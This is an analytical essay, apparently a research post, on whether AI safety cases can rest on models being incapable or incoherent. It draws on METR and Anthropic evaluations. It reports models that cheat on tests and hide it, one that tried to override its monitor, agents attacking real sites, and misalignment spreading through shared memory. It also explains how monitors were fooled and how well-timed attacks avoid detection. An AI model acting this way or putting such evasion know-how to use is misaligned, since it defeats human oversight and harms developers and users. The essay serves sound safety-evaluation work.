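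Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. Metavert reports that METR got three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of them robust. Using the lowest figure in a safety case would not be cautious, because a model that gets around a test's rules has shown some of the ability that the case needs to rule out.

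The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. Cotra estimates a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress at four months per doubling.

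Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily with each multiple of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth since Opus 4 has been in the harder range, so it isn't just an artefact of the scale.

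METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse where the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

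Critics think the horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on actual tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the comparison used the same models, the horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

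These results do not prove that a model is incapable of carrying out a harmful plan. A research assistant has to do the task it is given, even if the task is vague or depends on unwritten knowledge, whereas a model looking for a chance to do harm could wait for an easy one and might need to succeed only once. An 80% horizon is also the wrong measure when even a 5% chance of success would be unacceptable.

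Anthropic's own tests have reached their limits too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that when most of the company's autonomy tests could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research jobs. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones. The reason, quoted in Axios, was that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If two models both get nearly everything right, the test can't show whether the second is slightly or vastly better. Even if the model does fall short, the developer then can't measure by how much.

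### What METR found inside four developers

For its assessment of February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to their full written reasoning. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. On one benchmark, for example, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

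METR accepted that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This is a much narrower claim than that a model could not start one at all, and it depends on the company noticing something and responding. A safety case that uses METR's conclusion should therefore specify what would lead the company to investigate, since a rogue deployment might continue if nobody does.

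In a related experiment, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they need to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, but this inference holds only if a monitor reads that reasoning.

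METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. No repeat appears to have been published by early December. The existing finding on rogue deployments is nine months old and predates the release of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at one company, rather than rogue deployments, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

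### What Anthropic found about acting unnoticed

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic largely gave up the strict inability argument. It believed Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the listed pathways required if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The remaining argument was that the model could not reliably do these things in secret and without practice. Anthropic examined three abilities the model would need to do so.

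The first was opaque reasoning, which means working through a problem without writing the relevant thinking in readable text. Mythos Preview could handle much longer mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it didn't. It did no worse when testers replaced that reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests it wasn't relying on a hidden meaning in the wording. Anthropic concluded that the model should be significantly less capable of complex work in secret than in the open, but warned that subtle sandbagging might not need long reasoning and that models often leave important facts out of what they write.

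A training error adds some doubt. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the code that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning, so training may have influenced what the model wrote in that reasoning. Anthropic did not know whether this had a significant effect.

The second ability was keeping secrets. On SHADE-Arena, earlier models had almost never completed a hidden side task unnoticed while writing out long reasoning. Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. On a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own internal work, it did about as well as its predecessor. Neither Mythos Preview nor any other recent model that Anthropic tested reliably protected a secret password over long conversations.

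The third was careful action, which means choosing a good moment and holding back at bad ones. When testers told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of going unnoticed, it attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. On the private test, the same instruction lowered its success rate per attempt, so the 35% may be a coincidence. Anthropic also tested whether models could take an action at a chosen low frequency, which would help them avoid detection in an audit. None managed this under realistic conditions, and Mythos Preview was no better than earlier models.

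The difference between 3.8% and 35% matters even though the higher figure comes from a single task. A score of 3.8% satisfies the invented premise from earlier, that a model completes fewer than 5% of sabotage tasks unnoticed. But if a model can recognise the few opportunities where its chances are 35%, and acts only on those, the average over all tasks understates the danger. At ten attempts a month, it would be expected to complete more than three acts of sabotage a month, instead of about one every three months. A developer should therefore report the success rate on the attempts a model chooses to make, as well as on all tasks.

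Anthropic listed several weaknesses in these tests. None of the tests measured the specific acts in the pathways. Most put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to hide than a goal the model already had. Anthropic tried many prompts and a version of the model trained to refuse less often, and neither significantly raised the rate of unnoticed success. But Anthropic did not train the model on the hidden tasks themselves, and Mythos Preview could probably tell it was being tested.

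Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging for that reason, though it thought it unlikely. The model's scores on hidden side tasks fitted the trend across generations, and underperforming by just the right amount would have taken considerable skill. However, Anthropic was surprised that Opus 4.6 did better than the newer and generally stronger Mythos Preview on the password and low-frequency tests. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would detect the acts that most pathways require.

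In August, Anthropic extended this argument to stronger models in its claim about covert capabilities. It listed as limitations that these capabilities might be greater than it believed and might change suddenly with scale. The five-step plan example shows how they could change suddenly even if the model's underlying skills did not.

### Whether a test can show what a model can't do

The basic objection to all these tests is that they can establish only a lower limit on a model's ability. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with those prompts, those tools and that amount of computing power, and another team might soon find a better method.

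One reply is to leave a safety margin. A developer doesn't need to know a model's exact limit if the model is so far below the danger point that no plausible improvement in elicitation would bring it there. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry far more than the expected load. UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* accepts this approach for models with low enough capabilities. It adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and possible sandbagging matter more.

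A margin that looks large can still leave a considerable risk. Suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person 160 hours, about 13 times as long as a model's 50% horizon of 12 hours. If success falls with length as slowly as it did for GPT-5, the model would still have about an 11% chance of completing a typical task of that length. If its true horizon is 66 hours, the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the chance is about 33%. The margin is useful only if the developer can measure the model's ability much more precisely than METR's interval does.

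Another reply is to make the elicitation stronger than anything a real adversary could manage. If a team that can retrain the model gains little from months of further effort, the remaining hidden ability is probably small. This works best for ordinary skills such as programming, but Anthropic found that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would probably make it unrealistically good at secrecy. It suggested training the model to have a hidden goal instead and measuring how well it keeps that goal secret in ordinary use. This would also avoid instructions that suggest the model is being tested.

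Developers can also draw on evidence from wide use. If a great many people have tried to get a model to do something and none has succeeded, that is stronger evidence that the model can't do it than a failure by one small team. METR took notable absences of such success into account in its assessment. But customers mostly try to get useful work out of a model, and very few test whether it could sabotage its developer. A new internal model also has no record of wide use, and it may cause harm before it has one.

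The best defense of the incapability premise relies on the models' architecture rather than on failed tests. METR concluded from information about the architecture that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Better prompting can't remove this limit, but it applies only to reasoning, so it doesn't rule out harmful acts that need little thought. A developer that changed the architecture would also no longer be able to use this argument.

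None of these replies fully answers the objection. A margin and thorough elicitation can be enough for a model far below the danger point, but a developer whose model is near that point may be unable to make the argument. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

### Results that would end the premise

Some results would show that the incapability premise is false:

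- After training and instructions to try, the model completes the listed harmful tasks unnoticed more often than the safety case allows.
- Its success rate stays within the limit on average but exceeds it on the opportunities that the model picks for itself, and the result holds up on other tasks.
- The model carries out one of the listed harms in real use, and nobody notices until afterwards.

Other results remove the evidence for the premise without showing that it is false. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a developer can no longer use that test to show a safety margin. If a few days of extra elicitation raise a score from 2% to 20%, the earlier score mostly reflected too little elicitation, and the developer doesn't yet know how much higher it could go. If testers find that the model held back on a sabotage test, they should disregard its low scores on similar tests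 until they can rerun those tests in a way that prevents it from holding back. And if a new model does nearly as well on difficult tasks without readable reasoning as with it, the developer can no longer assume that a monitor would see the model forming a complex plan.

Incapability is harder to show if the model can complete every step of a plan in separate tests. The model might still fail to put the steps together, as the weak results on strategic judgement suggest. But since there would be no single step that the model is known to be unable to do, the developer would need to test the whole plan in a safe simulation.

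## How both premises can fail at once

A developer with evidence for both premises can treat them as two separate barriers only if the premises are independent. In that case, if the incoherence premise has a 5% chance of being false and the incapability premise has a 10% chance, the chance that both are false is 0.5%. But if one change in the model could make both false, they share a weakness, like the fluid line in the earlier example of car brakes, and multiplying the two chances is incorrect.

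### What one jump in ability does to the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 8% chance that the next model is far more capable than its developer expects. After such a jump, the incoherence premise has a 50% chance of being false and the incapability premise has an 80% chance. If their overall chances of being false are 5% and 10% respectively, their chances of being false without a jump must be about 1.1% and 3.9%.

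| | Jump | No jump | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| Incoherence premise false | 50% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Incapability premise false | 80% | 3.9% | 10% |
| Both false | 40% | 0.04% | 3.2% |

The "both false" figures for the jump and no-jump cases assume that the premises are independent within each case. The overall figure is then:

chance that both are false = (0.08 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.92 × 0.011 × 0.039) ≈ 0.032

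The joint chance of 3.24% is more than six times the 0.5% that the developer got by multiplying, although neither premise has become less likely to be true. About 99% of the joint risk comes from the jump, so more evidence about ordinary updates would hardly help. Halving the 3.9% would lower the joint chance only to 3.22%, while halving the chance of a jump would lower it to about 1.6%.

The example also shows why a developer shouldn't keep relying on one premise after the other fails. If the incapability premise turns out to be false, the chance that the incoherence premise is also false rises from 5% to 32%.

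Nobody knows the chance of a jump or its effects this precisely. But the chance that both premises are false can't be higher than the smaller of the two separate chances, which is 5% here. A cautious reviewer should use that figure unless the developer gives good reasons for a lower one.

Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". This limitation applies to both premises, since capabilities bear on the incapability premise and propensities on the incoherence premise. There is a recent precedent for a jump in capability, since Anthropic found a larger difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than between its previous releases.

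A jump could weaken both premises through how developers train models, what evidence they rely on, or when the model chooses to act. Both premises can also fail at once without a new model, if misalignment spreads between running copies.

### Training for long tasks

Developers want agents that can finish tasks lasting hours or days, so they reward them for doing so in training. An agent that loses track of its aim halfway through earns less reward. Training therefore favours models that hold an aim over many steps and find ways around obstacles. A harmful plan of the same length requires the same skills, so this training weakens the incapability premise.

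The incoherence premise also weakens if the habit of holding an aim carries over to aims beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update lists this as a possible source of misalignment. Rewarding long-term planning and reasoning about consequences could, in theory, lead a model to seek power in deployment, even if training rewarded only benign outcomes. Each training example might look harmless, so a reviewer could read the data without noticing the problem.

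This is the more speculative part of the argument, because holding an aim throughout a three-day project is different from holding it across unrelated projects. Anthropic also checked for training tasks that reward goals reaching far beyond the task, or that a model could do better on by gaining power or resources. No task rated highly on these criteria. Mowshowitz, discussing the August version of this check, objects that it assumes the model does each task in the intended way. If a task is impossible or too difficult to do honestly, training may reward the model for getting around the rules.

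Anthropic's reward-seeking snapshot of Opus 4.8 is some evidence that one kind of training can affect both premises. According to Mowshowitz, the snapshot pursued reward in settings unlike its training, and it became much more aware of tests and graders. When investigators told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its attempts or override its monitor. On a set of impossible coding tasks, it cheated significantly less when investigators described the exercise as a test for cheating. The same description hardly changed the behaviour of the model as it was before this training.

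The snapshot therefore simultaneously acquired a drive that spanned tasks and a tendency to hide it. However, Anthropic had set out to create a reward-seeker. Trying to hide a drive is also easier than hiding it successfully. The snapshot sometimes declined to cheat, and it looked fairly well aligned when nothing in the context suggested a reward or a grader.

A model that still has a steady harmful goal at the end of training is also more likely than usual to be good at hiding it, because training tends to filter out misalignment that is easy to see. Anthropic points out that misalignment which appears in many situations is more likely to show up during training, where the developer can penalise it. If it survives, it is more likely to be the careful kind that looks harmless to the people and systems overseeing training. Narrow misalignment may never have appeared in training, so it may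 have had no such pressure.

### Evidence that relies on the model's inability to hide

When an audit finds no steady goal, the model may have none or may have one that the audit missed. Anthropic set out three possibilities for Mythos Preview: the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, it had some but hid them, or it had some that the assessment did not bring out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic considered hiding unlikely because Mythos Preview seemed too weak at keeping secrets and at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. The evidence for the incoherence premise therefore depends partly on the evidence for the incapability premise.

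Losing that support can have a large effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a steady harmful goal. An audit would find such a goal 90% of the time if the model can't hide it, but only 10% of the time if it can. A clean audit would then reduce the 10% to about 1% if the model can't hide a goal, but only to about 9% if it can. Discovering that the model is good at hiding therefore removes nearly all the reassurance the audit provided, though it doesn't prove that the model has a harmful goal.

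In the April assessment, Anthropic described its overall estimate as having two pillars, one concerning whether the model would attempt something harmful and the other whether monitoring and security would stop it. It used the tests of covert ability to support both. Anthropic described its sources of evidence as often independent, but if these tests were wrong, both pillars would be weaker.

By August, Anthropic had made this dependence explicit. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic as saying that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Judging by the Anthropic report, one of these appears to be the claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. That claim rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the alignment assessment, both of which count the absence of visible misconduct as evidence. Another appears to be the claim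 that Anthropic would probably prevent most reversible harms, which assumes that its monitors would catch at least one of several attempts. They are less likely to do so if the model can evade them.

Some of the evidence would still hold. For example, a model can't distort a check of training tasks that happens before its own training. But Mowshowitz reports that a Claude model now does the check for power-seeking, so the developer would have to ask whether that model could be hiding something.

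The claim about covert capability is hard to test. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. If it did, it would score low to hide those capabilities.

The claim also has to hold for each new model. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. The model may still rarely succeed at these, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. But its much lower attack rate in UK AISI's simulations is harder to interpret, because either better motives or skill at hiding could produce that result. The developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model reveals.

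### Attempts that wait for a good chance

A model that judges its chances poorly will attempt harmful acts that are bound to fail, and people will see some of the failures, but a model that judges them well won't make those attempts. Mowshowitz argues that a model tries a strategy only if the strategy might work and is worth the risk, or if the model isn't smart enough to realise that it won't work. A model may therefore switch suddenly from holding back to acting, and may do so well after it gains the necessary ability. Mowshowitz compares this with people who have only one chance at something risky, and who often wait until they are cornered, about to lose the option, or nearly certain to succeed.

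A clean record can be misleading. Suppose a clumsy model has 1,000 opportunities to cause harm. It tries ten of them more or less at random, succeeds once and gets caught nine times. Its successor has the same harmful drive but tries only the two opportunities where it has a 90% chance of success. On average, the successor succeeds 1.8 times and gets caught 0.2 times. The harm has nearly doubled, but visible failures have fallen by a factor of 45.

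Anthropic acknowledged in April that a misaligned model might decide it must not get caught, and so do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after release. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would have expected some intermediate failures first. That reasoning is reasonable if ability grows in small steps, since a slightly weaker model with the same motives would probably have misjudged its chances of going unnoticed. It is less reassuring after a large jump in ability, and Anthropic gave its experience with earlier models less weight when it assessed Mythos Preview.

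Anthropic also gave a statistical reason to expect a misaligned model to attack more than once. Suppose the model decides independently at each good opportunity whether to attack. Even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it has about a 63% chance of making either none or at least two.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks because it combines about a 37% chance of no attacks with a 26% chance of two or more. If the model attacks at all, there is about a 58% chance that it does so only once. Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to match that rate so precisely, but at a lower rate, a model that attacks is even more likely to do so only once, which might leave the developer just one chance to catch it.

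### Spread between running copies

The drive could be in the model from the start, as assumed so far, or it could become common after release, even if pre-release tests were accurate. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. It considers this spread the most plausible near-term route to models that consistently work against their developers, but thinks it quite unlikely for current models because their reliability, stealth and long-term planning are not good enough.

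The argument begins with a model whose motives are mostly benign. In some rare situation, perhaps when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task, one copy adopts a harmful long-term goal. That copy then influences what other copies read, and some of them adopt the goal too. Ambitious goals are especially likely to spread because a copy that has one can improve its chance of success by recruiting others, while a copy whose drive ends with its task has little reason to recruit.

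Spread may require less skill than hiding a goal from auditors, because during testing there is no active goal to hide. Although current models mostly know only what is in their present input, Redwood Research argues that changing that input may be enough for spread to occur. Copies share codebases and read the internet, and a rogue copy might alter the prompts or memory files that others use. The spread need not be deliberate, since a model may continue a pattern of behaviour it finds in its context. Redwood Research expects the risk to grow as developers give models longer-lasting memory and let them keep learning after release.

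Whether a rare drive becomes common depends on how many other runs each affected run passes it on to. Suppose a drive arises spontaneously in ten runs a month. If each affected run passes it on to 0.5 others on average, the total comes to about 20 runs. If each passes it on to two, the tenth round of spread alone adds about 10,000. A developer who knows only that the drive arises spontaneously in one run per million can't tell which will happen.

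Spread can undermine the incapability premise as well, because copies that help each other are no longer acting unaided. They could also share knowledge. Anthropic reported in April that its monitors caught 14 out of 15 attacks generated by a model, but almost none of those that used the best strategy a human tester had found. Anthropic reassured readers that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't discover and exploit such weaknesses by itself. But if one copy did discover a weakness and recorded it where others could read it, the others would no longer need to find it themselves.

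### Examples of spread

Redwood Research's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research interprets this as a once-spurious trait that spread during deployment. The case suggests that a model's character can change after release without further training. However, the behaviour was public and obvious, so it is little evidence that a harmful goal could spread unnoticed.

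The intrusion into Hugging Face was closer to the danger in a safety case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that reasoned they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it. It is unclear how much their peers' actions influenced them. The agents probably wouldn't have found their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so contact may have mainly reinforced existing misbehavior.

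Anthropic has also tested whether an audit would catch misalignment that depends on memory. Researchers trained a model to start putting flaws into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same external memory file. The audit missed this misalignment, although audits had caught misaligned models in all of Anthropic's earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to train it.

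Anthropic noted that the model would have caused no harm in its current internal use, because nothing there would have triggered the behaviour. A new tool or memory system could introduce a trigger. A developer that adds shared memory to a deployed model should therefore reconsider the incoherence premise, even if the model is unchanged.

### The reassurance in the Mythos Preview report

Redwood Research compared documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta and found that only Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview explicitly discussed spread in a particular deployment.

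In April, Anthropic argued that copies would have to communicate mainly through text that monitors or employees might read. If a large amount of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. The first attempt to spread a harmful goal might also fail, or produce misbehaviour that was easy to spot. Copies could communicate with less monitoring on the open internet, but Anthropic considered this risk low because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. It also thought the model usually lacked the care and strategic skill to plan a way around Anthropic's defences.

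Redwood Research largely agreed with this assessment of Mythos Preview, but found the discussion ad hoc because Anthropic did not mention it in its overall conclusions. Redwood also expected the model's lack of skill to stop being a barrier soon. Anthropic would then need a new argument, and Redwood doubted that either of two obvious candidates would be enough.

One argument is that earlier deployments showed no attempts to spread, so the next one probably won't either. That would be fairly reasonable if the deployments were alike. But greater ability makes spread possible, so as ability rises, a developer can't keep citing the lack of past failures as its main evidence. After the Grok case, Redwood Research also doubted that deployments would remain free of failures.

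The other candidate is that a model that doesn't plan when to start will make its first attempts at bad moments and get caught. Redwood Research replies that misaligned copies might not try without a good opportunity, so their attempts could cluster where they are most likely to succeed. Catching some early attempts wouldn't rule out a later success.

It adds that copies with goals limited to the current task may take more risks, because they can't wait for a better moment. If short-lived goals make copies reckless and lasting goals make them patient, the acts that people discover will mostly come from short-lived goals, even if some copies have lasting ones. A record of unrelated lapses is therefore weaker evidence for the incoherence premise than it appears.

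Redwood Research wants Anthropic to add spread as a separate risk pathway and to discuss whether a model's motives will stay stable throughout a deployment. Mowshowitz lists the eight pathways in the August report, and spread is not one of them.

### Reasons the premises may not fail together

The premises won't necessarily fail together. A more capable model may be no more coherent, and the hot mess results for language models were mixed on this point. If a jump had no effect on the incoherence premise in the earlier example, the chance that both premises were false would be 0.5% after all.

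Better alignment training could lower the joint chance further. Suppose the advances behind a jump in capability also reduced the chance of a steady harmful goal to 2% after the jump. With the overall chances still at 5% and 10%, the joint chance would be about 0.3%, so multiplying the separate chances would overstate the risk.

Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model at the time by a significant margin, even though it was much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic had also found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, although it had tested this on much weaker models.

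Even so, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment risk than any model it had released before. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. Better motives make a model less likely to attempt harm, but people give a more capable and trusted model more access and less supervision.

If progress is gradual, auditors could also discover one failure before the other. A steady goal that affects a model's behavior in many situations gives them many chances to find it, perhaps before models are good at hiding it. Or tests might show that models are getting better at hiding before any model has a harmful goal to hide. Mythos Preview improved on one test of secrecy but did worse than Opus 4.6 on others, which suggests that covert abilities don't all develop at once.

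Such a warning helps only if somebody notices it in time. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during Anthropic's testing, and that some of them attacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

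## Setting expiry conditions

A developer can decide in advance when its safety case will expire, so that it doesn't have to rely on someone noticing a warning in time. An expiry condition can be a date, a measured threshold or an event. Each type misses something that another would catch, so a safety case should include all three and expire as soon as any one is met.

### Dates, thresholds and events

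| Condition | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Three months after the evidence was complete | Gradual changes that nobody is measuring | A sudden jump before the date |
| Measured threshold | The model completes 5% of sabotage tasks unnoticed | Faster progress than expected, if somebody runs the test | Abilities outside the test, sandbagging, and growth between tests |
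| Event | The developer gives the model a shared memory | Changes in the model or its setting, even if no score moves | Gradual change, and events that nobody reports |

An expiry date requires no measurement, and a model's behaviour in tests can't delay it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches a case that deployment poses no unacceptable risk within a one-year lifetime. This could mean that the developer will withdraw or re-examine the system after a year, or just that the argument covers one year of risk. Only the first is an expiry condition, so a developer should specify which it means. A year is also a long time in AI development. If time horizons double every four months, the developer's newest model at the end of the year will have a time horizon eight times as long as that of its newest model at the start.

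Google DeepMind has promised to update its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year, and says it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) endorses the monitoring but recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without that detail, the developer can decide that any finding isn't serious enough to require an update.

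Google DeepMind combined a threshold with a schedule for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It set an alert threshold below each critical level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. This assumption holds only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the capability gains between tests.

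That progress is partly deliberate. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine its own case. Barrett and colleagues want the case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and want reviewers to ask for a justification of how long it stays valid.

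A developer can also base its threshold on an ability that tends to appear before the dangerous one. For sabotage, this might be the ability to keep a password secret throughout a long conversation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that all companies use a standard list of such "precursory capabilities" and commit to producing safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment.

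An expiry threshold has no effect if nobody measures the model against it. METR warns that it may not measure a model's time horizon until after release, and may skip some models. A case that expires "when METR reports a horizon above 20 hours" might therefore never expire. The developer should set a deadline for the measurement and, if there is no result by then, treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

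Expiry conditions based on events cover changes that no test of the model would detect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives several such changes as reasons to revise a case: new risk pathways, newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and other steps in a harmful plan becoming easier.

### The conditions in the pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 ends with a table of 13 claims that its argument depends on and circumstances that could invalidate each. The table is still one of the most useful examples because it links specific observations to specific claims. However, it gives no dates, and Anthropic wrote that the circumstances would undermine a claim only "in the absence of further investigation and evidence". Most of them are therefore triggers for further investigation rather than expiry conditions.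 Anthropic expected a full revision and re-approval only for the larger changes in how a model reasons.

The circumstances differ in how early a developer could know about them:

| Circumstance | Earliest point at which the developer could know |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with at least five times as many episodes | When planning the training |
| Pretraining gains equivalent to five times the compute | Partly when planning, fully after pretraining |
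| A new mechanism that moves far more reasoning out of readable text, in a model at least competitive with Opus 4 | The mechanism when designing the model, its performance after training |
| Skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then declines without explanation | During training |
| Reasoning gains worth three months of early-2025 progress | After training, before deployment |
| Less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test | After training, if testers find the right method |
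| An audit finds worrying new goals, or a deliberately misaligned model gets past the whole audit | After a dedicated study |
| Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model | Before deployment |
| Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful sight of the model's behaviour | Before deployment |
| The model does nearly all the work in a critical safety or security function | Before deployment, though it may happen gradually |
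| A similar model can insert a working backdoor or steal model weights | In a test, or after an incident |
| A model that passed its audit attempts something egregiously misaligned | Only afterwards |
| A major government relies heavily on an AI model, or another AI developer uses Claude at scale | Usually afterwards, from outside reports |

The developer controls many of the early conditions, so it can make them real expiry conditions. For example, it can refuse to start a training run until somebody has decided whether the current case would cover the resulting model. The conditions at the bottom of the table are still worth including, but the harm may already have happened by the time they occur.

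The condition on sabotage tests is much weaker than it sounds. It applies when a new method lets a model achieve less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on any of the tests, and the improvement seems to reflect real ability. But Opus 4 failed most of the time, so halving its failures would require an enormous increase in success. For SHADE-Arena, counting every run without an unnoticed success as a failure gives:

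| Setting | Opus 4's success rate | Success rate needed to meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the extended reasoning | 0% | Over 50% |
| No extended reasoning or hidden scratchpad | 17% | Over 58% |
| Hidden scratchpad | 26% | Over 63% |

A model could go from never succeeding to succeeding in 49% of runs without meeting the condition. Mythos Preview's 3.8%, which Anthropic later treated as a notable change, would have fallen far short of it. When a model normally fails, the developer should set a limit on the success rate, such as the 5% in the earlier invented premise.

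The condition on reasoning gains may have the opposite problem of being too fine to measure. Three months of progress lengthens the time horizon by about 35% if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by about 68% if it doubles every four. Either gain would be too small to detect with a confidence interval as wide as METR's for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not specify a test for this condition. It did sensibly define the three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, so the condition takes effect after six weeks if progress doubles in speed.

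The fivefold limit on reinforcement learning (training by reward) is easy to check, but it counts episodes and ignores their length. Three times as many episodes, each three times as long, would mean nine times as much training without reaching the limit. Anthropic also compares each new model with the previous one that the report covers, so two successive models could each stay under the limit with four times as many episodes as their predecessor, a sixteenfold increase overall. This comparison suits Anthropic's claim that progress is gradual, which rules out large steps. But a developer also needs a limit relative to the model it studied. Anthropic's condition on reasoning gains provides one by comparing new models with Opus 4.

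Small updates can add up in the same way. Anthropic exempted "patch" training that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment. Twenty patches at 4% each would total 80% of that compute. It would be safer to count all the training since the last audit together.

The limit of 25 technical staff is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to how much of the model's work they read. As agents take on more work, the same 25 people might read a shrinking share of it. Anthropic had better measures available in its monitoring coverage and catch rate. For more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor checked 10% of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one early test, the monitor caught 50% of simulated attacks while flagging about 0.1% of ordinary traffic. A developer could make the safety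 case expire if coverage or the catch rate falls below the level the case relied on.

Reasoning outside readable text is the most useful expiry condition in the table. The incapability premise depends heavily on models having to write out complex plans, and a developer knows when it is designing a model that wouldn't need to write them out. The developer can therefore end the old safety case before the new model exists.

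### Compute and loss as thresholds

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is an increasingly poor guide to ability, though it is attractive as a threshold because the developer knows it in advance and the model can't fake it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many used considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning. A case that expired at 10^26 operations would have stayed in force through most of a year of rapid progress. However, according to a reply to backslashN, the largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more.

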